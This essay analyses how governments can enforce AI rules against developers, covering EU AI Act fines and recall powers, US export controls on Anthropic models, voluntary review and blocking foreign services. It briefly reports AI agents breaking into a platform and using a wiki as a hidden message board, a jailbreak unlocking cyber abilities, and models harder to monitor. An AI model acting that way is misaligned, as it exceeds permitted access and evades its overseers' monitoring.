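A country's ability to enforce its law against a foreign AI developer depends on what the developer has within that country's jurisdiction, such as a subsidiary, a bank account, staff, or customers who owe it money. Courts in the developer's home country are unlikely to help. American courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, but California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties. The EU therefore could not expect a court in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, to collect its regulatory fines.

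### When defiance pays

The earlier calculation assumed that a developer which does not comply earns nothing in the host country. Without that assumption, the developer has another option, which is to keep serving the country and ignore its regulator. Let K be the cost of the cheapest way to comply, which is C + min(D, L) in the earlier terms. Let b be the share of the profit V that the government can cut off by blocking the product, and P the penalty the developer expects to pay. Compliance earns V − K and defiance earns (1 − b)V − P, so compliance is the better of the two if

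K < bV + P

When the government can block the product completely, b is 1, and the developer complies whenever V is greater than K, as before, even without a penalty. When the government cannot block it at all, b is 0, and the developer complies only if P is greater than K, so a larger market no longer helps the regulator. With no block and no penalty, the developer with a cheap separate version, for whom V is 15 and K is 4, earns 11 by complying and 15 by defying. In a market ten times as large, it would earn 146 by complying and 150 by defying, so it would still defy.

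P can be much smaller than the fine in the statute. If the regulator has a 50 percent chance of imposing a fine of 10, but the developer has only 2 within reach of the country's courts, P is 1. Even partly effective blocking can make up for this. If the government could cut off 30 percent of the developer's profit, defiance would cost the developer 4.5 in lost sales alone, more than the 4 it would spend on complying.

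A developer that obeys an outright refusal loses all of V, its earnings in the country, so without a block it obeys only if the penalty P exceeds V. Keeping a profitable model out of a market therefore takes a much larger penalty than getting the same model tested.

### Whom the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider has its offices (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider is roughly the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, which includes every frontier model.

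The Act reaches further for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applications. It covers a foreign provider even if people in the EU use only the system's output. An American firm that ranks job applicants on a server in Ohio for an employer in Lyon would have to follow it. The Act has no such rule for the underlying models, so whether it covers a foreign developer's model depends on what counts as placing that model on the market.

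Under the AI Act, a provider places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. Freshfields, a law firm, lists the Commission's examples, which include an API, a cloud service, a public repository, and a copy on a customer's own machines. The Act's preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also includes direct download. DeepSeek's argument would therefore fail under the Act, because a developer can place a model on the EU market without an office, a server or a paying customer there.

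Developers can avoid some of this by explicitly excluding the EU, as Meta did in its Llama licences. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the Commission's guidelines keep the original developer responsible for a model that others build into their products, unless the developer has excluded distribution in the EU. If it has, responsibility passes to the company that brings the model into the EU in its own product, and the Commission may find that company easier to reach.

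Drug regulators can hold an importer responsible when the maker is abroad. The AI Act also gives importers and distributors duties, but Freshfields notes that these roles exist only for AI systems, not for general-purpose models. When someone in Europe sends a request to a model in Virginia, no company imports anything, so officials have no importer to hold responsible.

### The representative in Europe

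The Act requires an authorised representative in place of an importer. Under Article 54, in the translation on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required technical documents and keeps a copy for ten years. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on these models, can contact the representative instead of the provider about any compliance question.

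Open-weight developers do not need a representative if they release their model under a free licence and publish information about its architecture and use, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold meant to capture the most capable models. A frontier developer therefore needs a representative even if it releases its weights openly.

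A representative gives the AI Office a contact in Europe but few assets to seize. It can be a law firm or specialist agency that holds none of the developer's money, and the article on fines applies to providers, with no mention of their representatives. If a representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office would get a useful warning but lose its European contact just as the dispute began.

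It is hard to tell whether Chinese developers have appointed representatives, because Article 54 requires a representative to show its mandate to the AI Office on request but does not require anyone to announce the appointment. More is public about who has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories in August 2025, and it is unclear whether any has joined since. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

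Refusing to sign the Code breaks no law. Non-signatories still have to comply with the Act, and the European Commission asks them to report how they intend to do so. Meta objects to the Code but, unlike DeepSeek in its answer to the Italians, does not dispute the EU's authority over the company. Meta has a large advertising business in Europe, so it could hardly expect to keep its assets out of the EU's reach.

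### From a question to a recall

The European Commission can begin by asking for documents. Under *Article 91*, its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or misleading answer.

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of member states. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It may use outside experts and ask for access through an API or to the source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, goes further by letting officials ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. Officials can also tell the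 developer to switch off any logging that would show what they were testing.

On paper this power is as intrusive as an FDA factory inspection, and it likewise depends on the developer's cooperation. European officials cannot walk into a data centre in Virginia and copy the weights. If a foreign factory refuses inspection, the FDA can turn away its shipments at the border, but the Commission has no shipment to stop when a developer refuses. It can fine the developer or order it to take the model off the market, but both also depend on the developer.

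Article 93 contains the power closest to a veto. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" and accept commitments from the provider, which it can then make binding. The article does not let it order a network operator to block a service or an app store to remove it.

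Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that does not do what it requests, breaks the Act's other rules, gives misleading information or denies access to a model. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The provider has a right to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, with at least 21 days to do so in writing, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

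Whether 3 percent is enough depends on what the Commission wants. Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of €20 billion, earns €2 billion of it in the EU, and spends half of that €2 billion on running its models. Its EU profit is €1 billion a year, and its largest possible fine is €600 million. If meeting the EU's conditions cost €200 million a year, the threat of that fine would be a good reason to meet them. But if the Commission told the developer to withdraw all its models, it would give up €1 billion a year to avoid a €600 million fine.

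Defying an order would be riskier than it appears from those numbers alone. The Commission could presumably fine the company again if it kept the model on the market, and European business customers would not want to depend on a model that the EU had ordered withdrawn. An order would also probably concern one model, and withdrawing it would cost the company much less than losing its whole European business. Still, the limit on fines suits a system meant to make developers improve their models, and it would be rather low for a system in which refusals were expected to be common.

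### Can the EU stop a model before release?

The AI Act has no general approval step for models, so a developer does not have to submit test results and wait for permission, however capable the model is. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

The Commission may still learn about a model well before its release, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk. Developers that signed the Code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a report on each such model at about the time of release. But a developer can release the model without waiting for a reply to either document.

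One sentence in the July 2026 procedural rules comes closer to a veto. In urgent cases that risk serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the European Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

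The Commission can use this emergency power only if it can show both danger and a breach of the Act. The second condition is awkward because most of the duties on models begin only when the model reaches the market, though a missing representative or notification might qualify as a breach. A developer could also challenge the power itself. The Commission adopted these rules under two articles of the Act that authorise it to arrange the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines, and a court might well doubt that such details include the power to ban a product.

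Even if courts uphold the power, a developer can release a model in Europe unless the Commission acts, whereas a drug needs approval before it can be sold. If officials are busy or unsure, the model goes on sale.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. Soares reports that the AI Office then had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

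The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests asked about safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies, roughly the number of people on the compliance team. These companies had not published a summary of their training data or talked informally with the AI Office.

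The requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. Developers of general-purpose models may not ignore a request, because Article 101 covers failure to comply.

On 11 September the Commission publicly mentioned its strongest power, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and on 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account that quotes Regnier from the news agency AFP, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific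 incidents. It also reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The companies had given the agency access without any public order.

The Commission's next known step, taken by late November, was to ask OpenAI and Anthropic more questions: how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these requests and an open letter urging EU leaders to use all available powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, publishes the newsletter.

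As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine on a model developer or an order to restrict a model under the Act. Four months is too short to conclude that it never will, particularly since investigations under other EU digital laws have taken years. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly cooperated so far, which is consistent with their interests, because answering questions takes little effort and both companies have subsidiaries and many customers in the EU. Nobody knows yet what either would do if told to give up a profitable model.

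The Commission has meanwhile approached companies that are easier to reach. An EU ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. On the same day the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps being available on their services, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported. It acted under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, probably because an app store is easier to find than the maker of each app. Earlier in the year it had opened a formal investigation of the social network X under the same law over sexual images from the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

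### A developer with nothing in Europe

A fine alone may achieve little, as the case of Clearview AI shows. The American company collected photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview said that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch authority said that earlier fines had not changed the company's conduct, and began looking into whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

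Clearview's V in Europe was close to zero, it had almost no assets there, and its K was large because it would have had to remove Europeans from its database. Neither exclusion from the market nor a fine gave it much reason to comply. Personal liability for its directors might, because a director who flies to Amsterdam comes within reach of the Dutch authorities, as the officer of the Lotus came within reach of Turkey's when his ship docked in Constantinople.

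A Chinese developer of open-weight models could be in a similar position. If it earns nothing in Europe and keeps no money there, a €15 million fine would have no practical effect, and the developer would have no financial reason to comply with a request to withdraw the model. (Whether anyone can recall published weights is a separate problem.) A developer that sells subscriptions or API access to Europeans is more exposed, because the money passes through banks and payment companies that European courts can reach. So are companies such as Alibaba, which has cloud and retail businesses in Europe. The developer's nationality matters less here than whether it has valuable business or assets in Europe.

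An order can still limit a model's use when the developer ignores it. European banks, hospitals and public agencies are subject to European courts, and few would build a service on a model that the Commission had ordered its developer to withdraw. The order would discourage them roughly as a lack of FDA approval discourages doctors and insurers, but it would have much less effect on a student using the chatbot at home.

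### India's two-week permission rule

India briefly asked for something closer to a release veto. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indians AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. It also asked them to report within 15 days on the steps they had taken. A few days earlier, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law over its chatbot Gemini's answer to a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

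Technology founders and investors objected at once, partly because every language model is unreliable to some degree. On 4 March the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the requirement applied to large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that no longer required permission and asked platforms to label such models as possibly unreliable.

In the advisory, the ministry claimed a veto but did not set out the rest of an approval system, namely the tests a developer should run, the results that would satisfy the government, and how long a decision would take. The advisory's legal force was also doubtful, since the ministry had issued it as advice under existing rules for online platforms and Parliament had not passed a law on AI models.

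Much of the protest came from people who wanted to build AI businesses in India, and the ministry gave way before any foreign company had openly tested the rule. The reversal therefore does not show that foreign developers forced India to back down by threatening to leave. India's huge number of internet users gave it some leverage, but it had no procedure for using that leverage.

### Retaliation by the developer's home country

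Even a regulator that can collect a fine may hesitate if the developer's home government threatens to retaliate. In July 2026 the European Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. In August 2025 he had already threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That December the US trade representative named European firms that might face restrictions in return, including the French AI developer Mistral.

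A tariff threat like this can involve far more money than the fine that provokes it. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024. Raising tariffs on those goods by one percentage point would come to about €5 billion a year, roughly six times the Google fine. American importers and consumers would bear part of the cost, so the comparison exaggerates the harm to Europe. But a Commission official who considers fining an AI developer must also consider the effect on carmakers and wine growers, who have nothing to do with the case.

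The EU has responded that it has a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory, and that its rules apply to all companies wherever they come from. Its 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument also allows it to answer economic pressure with its own restrictions, including on services. The Google fine shows that American threats have not stopped the Commission from enforcing its digital laws. The threats may still affect which cases it opens and how large the fines are. Outsiders would find this difficult to detect, because there is no public record of fines that officials decide not to propose.

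American politics could also weaken the threat. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and EU leaders renewed their push for a global agreement on AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

A home government can lower the penalty a developer expects to pay abroad without any law that blocks foreign fines. It only has to make the host country expect to lose more than it would gain from enforcement. A host country much smaller than the EU would have less to threaten in return, so a developer could reasonably expect a lower penalty there even if the statute allowed the same fine.

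## Control by the developer's own government

A home government can shield its developers from foreign regulators, and it can also stop their models itself. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two models the company had launched three days earlier. That night, Anthropic switched both off for every customer worldwide.

American courts can freeze Anthropic's accounts and American police can arrest its executives, so the department did not have to threaten the company with the loss of a market. The size of the home market therefore hardly matters. Denmark is too small to make OpenAI pay for an expensive testing programme, but if OpenAI were a Danish company, a Danish law could keep its models off the market everywhere.

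The penalty for defying a home government can exceed what a model would earn worldwide. Suppose the model would make a worldwide profit of 150, and the government has power over the whole company, which is worth 3,000. A 10 percent chance of losing the company is an expected penalty of 300, twice the profit from the model.

The home country also does not have to block anything at its border, because a developer that offers hosted access can shut off that access worldwide at its own servers. But the home country's power over its own developers does not stop foreign rivals from offering an equivalent model, which would keep its veto from binding worldwide.

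### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the model for the general public, had safeguards that restricted much of the cybersecurity ability available in Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely to exist, as they do for every model on the market.

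The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. In it, he told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to the PYMNTS headline *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic disputed the order but complied within hours. Its older models stayed available.

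Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. The immediate cause seems to have been a warning from another American company, reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused.

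Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable 5 found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

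These accounts disagree about a testable fact. Someone could give GPT-5.5 the same code and compare the results. If GPT-5.5 did as well as Fable 5, the order removed very little danger, because GPT-5.5 remained on sale. If Fable 5 went on to produce working attacks that GPT-5.5 could not, any product-safety regulator would have made the same request to fix or withdraw it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

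The two sides negotiated daily, and on 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the licence requirement, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

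On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards, and more requests were redirected to weaker models. Anthropic may have repaired a serious weakness, or it may have accepted a worse product to end a dispute that was costing it money every day.

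### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

The order did not forbid Americans to use either model, but Anthropic withdrew both from Americans too because it could not tell on short notice which users were American.

American export law treats anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as foreign. A provider can usually estimate a customer's location from the internet connection, which is enough for geographic blocking, but it can't determine citizenship that way. Geographic blocking would have cut off an American on holiday in Toronto, who was allowed to use Fable 5, and let in a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle, who was not. Business accounts were even harder to screen, because one American company might have employees of a dozen nationalities sending requests through the same software.

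A developer can easily block Europe, but Anthropic had no easy way to make an Americans-only version. It would have had to check passports or residence papers for a service that it said reached hundreds of millions of people. Until it had done so, every request it answered risked breaking the order. The cost of a separate version (D, defined earlier) was therefore prohibitive that Friday evening, though it might have fallen over several months as Anthropic built a system for checking identity.

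The exemption of 26 June avoided the problem by listing organisations and allowing all their employees access, including foreign ones, instead of sorting individuals. Officials could have drafted the first order that way. It is unclear whether they expected a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic could obey that order at once only by shutting the models down.

### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, news emerged that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

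OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Sam Altman had told employees that during this phase the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reported. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But it said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

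The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, thirteen days after the limited launch. A White House official rejected that description, saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

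The official was probably right legally, since OpenAI had received no order. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market. It could expect to need the same officials' goodwill for GPT-5.7 and later models, much as a drug company needs the FDA's goodwill for its future drugs.

### Can using a model be an export?

American export law covers technology as well as physical goods. Under its deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these rules, can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. BIS had already used such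 letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter to Anthropic rested on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a 2018 statute that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for this concern, but found no precedent for responding with a licence requirement that covered all foreigners worldwide.

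The weaker part of the government's case is the claim that a person who uses a hosted model receives an export. Customers of Fable 5 send text and get text back, and never see the model's weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

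The government could respond that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation, so that access gradually gives away the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, gives a reason to doubt that this argument would succeed. Engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version, so it would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

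Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible. The weights best fit the definition of technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect its foreign employees but not its customers. He also suggests that some answers, such as instructions for an attack, could themselves count as controlled technology. That theory would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all use, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not identify any such answers.

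Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike down the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for the court to undo. No court appears to have ruled on the order itself.

In another case, a ruling took about six months. In late February and early March the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism (Fortune, 2026), and the government was expected to fight the ruling. The export order, by comparison, lasted eighteen days. A judge can suspend an order while the case is pending, but a developer that waits for a final judgment may find its model obsolete by the time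 it wins.

In November BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, not access to models. BIS had already said it would not enforce a Biden-era regulation that would have put model weights on the control list, and the November rule formally rescinded it, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the government wants to use export law against another model, it will probably have to send another letter.

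### Voluntary review and the threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out anything of the kind. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs officials to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

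The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission said that this order bars mandatory licensing, but its text is narrower. Section 3(c) provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The order therefore gave the government no veto over releases, but left in place any that the Commerce Department might already have had under export law.

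Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August and kept it confidential. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that it took place. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and said it was still unknown which models it covers. By then OpenAI had submitted its next flagship model, Astra, for review, and Altman called the process productive.

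The Cato Institute calls all this a "licensing system in disguise". It also criticizes the FDA's approach as slow and open to political abuse, but thinks companies under a formal system would at least get reasons for decisions and be able to appeal. Nobody outside the negotiations knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell on 12 June or safe enough on 30 June. Cato also expects companies that decline a voluntary review to face retaliation. Judge Lin's ruling partly supports that fear, although it concerned a different department and a different power.

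The government's security case is separate from how it handled the paperwork. If a model can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, a foreign intelligence service needs only an account to start using it, and a public consultation would give it months to do so. In his Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, Reed Albergotti also defends secrecy, arguing that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on what is coming, which helps with both attack and defence and is worth keeping private. He concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence.

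This defence is persuasive for the details of the cyber tests, which could help an attacker, but less so for the rest of the process. The government could publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can challenge it, and none of this would reveal anything about a vulnerability.

Anthropic does not object to a government veto in principle. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside evaluators find unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic complained that the order followed no such process, and that no frontier developer could release any model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall one. The second claim is probably fair if every model has such jailbreaks, as Anthropic believes, but it does not settle whether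 this jailbreak was narrow.

### Putting the veto into law

Several proposals in Congress would replace the improvised veto with a statutory one. A bipartisan House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

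Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Only the Commerce Department could seek a model's suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a danger to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. These details come from a Politico report that CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises.

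Under that draft, the June order would have required a judge's agreement and evidence of a possible disaster, not just a few minor vulnerabilities. Those thresholds are high, which is unsurprising because the veto would bind the company that wrote them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. By mid-October, Congress had passed no federal AI law.

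### Foreign rivals and developers who leave

The June order removed two Anthropic models and left every foreign competitor free to sell. Politico reported that the government's voluntary reviews would also cover only American developers, and only their top products. CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and left Silicon Valley uncertain while Chinese competitors gained ground.

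A gain in the use of Chinese models may not have come from the shutdown. Customers who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could switch to other American models, such as an older Claude model or GPT-5.5. A fair test would compare the use of Chinese models before, during and after the shutdown, subtract the growth already under way, and check whether customers went back to Fable 5 in July. An increase that disappeared when Fable 5 returned would matter much less than one that lasted.

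The longer-term risk is that foreign customers stop trusting American suppliers. Suppose a European bank gains 10 a year by using the best American model instead of a Chinese or French one, but would have to spend 50 on emergency repairs if the US government cut it off overnight. The American model is the better choice if the bank thinks the chance of a cutoff is below 20 percent a year. Before June 2026, few customers would have put the chance near that high. A second shutdown might change their minds. A published procedure with a few months' notice would make a sudden cutoff less likely and make it cheaper to prepare for one.

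Foreign rivals also limit how long a veto can protect anybody. If a developer in another country is six months behind, keeping an American model off the market for two years delays the dangerous ability by about six months, unless the other country also blocks its developer's model. The length of the delay depends partly on how closely open-weight models follow the leading ones.

Developers might also move abroad to escape the veto, as Carpenter and Ezell feared. An established American laboratory could register a headquarters in another country fairly easily, but moving its researchers, computing power and weights would be difficult. Export law is best suited to transfers like sending weights abroad, so Washington could require a licence for the move itself. A company that did leave would still want American customers, so the United States would keep the leverage of a very large host country.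 A small home country has less leverage over a developer that leaves, because giving up sales in a country like Denmark would lose the developer very little.

A developer's employees can leave a country more easily than the company can. Rozenshtein warns that controls on foreign employees would make it hard for American laboratories to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on. The June order kept Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards, from accessing the company's models for two weeks. Researchers who expect this to happen again could take jobs in London or Toronto, and founders could start new companies there. These losses would build up over years.

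Anthropic and OpenAI have so far preferred to bargain with the US government, and a company planning to leave the United States would have little reason to draft an American law giving the government a veto over its models. But the restrictions on both companies lasted less than three weeks, and a ban of a year or more would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

The home government also decides who benefits from the veto. When Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, American organisations got it back first, while allied countries that had used it for cyber defence were still waiting. European governments have since worried about being denied access to such models, as well as about what the models might do. A host country may also want to stop a model that the home country wants to sell. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", and his administration regards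 American dominance in AI as a national goal. If French or Indian officials fear a model that the US government allows to be released, they have to keep it out themselves.

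## Blocking AI services that run on foreign servers

A government that wants to keep out an AI model hosted abroad has nothing to seize at the border. The provider can refuse to serve users in the country. If the provider won't, the government has to order intermediaries between the developer and users to act, such as app stores, network operators and payment companies. It can also forbid the country's businesses and public agencies from using the model.

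### Who can cut off a foreign service

The provider can usually block more users than anyone else, because every request passes through its servers, whether from an app, a website or an API. Freshfields' *Italian ban on AI chatbot lifted* describes how browsers with an Italian internet address could no longer reach ChatGPT after Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against it in 2023. Blocking by internet address stops most ordinary users, but it does not stop people whose connection appears to come from another country, usually because they use a virtual private network (VPN), or customers of foreign companies that have built the model into their own products.

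A determined provider can do more than check internet addresses. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) reports that early ChatGPT accounts also required a phone number from a permitted country, and that OpenAI took further steps in July 2024 because it kept detecting API traffic from China. But a provider that blocks a country only to satisfy that country's regulator has little reason to try this hard to exclude customers it would like to keep.

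Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores in a single country, so new users there can't find it where most people look for apps. Phones that already have the app generally keep it, and people can open a website without going through an app store. ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's website kept working after its app was removed from South Korean stores in February 2025.

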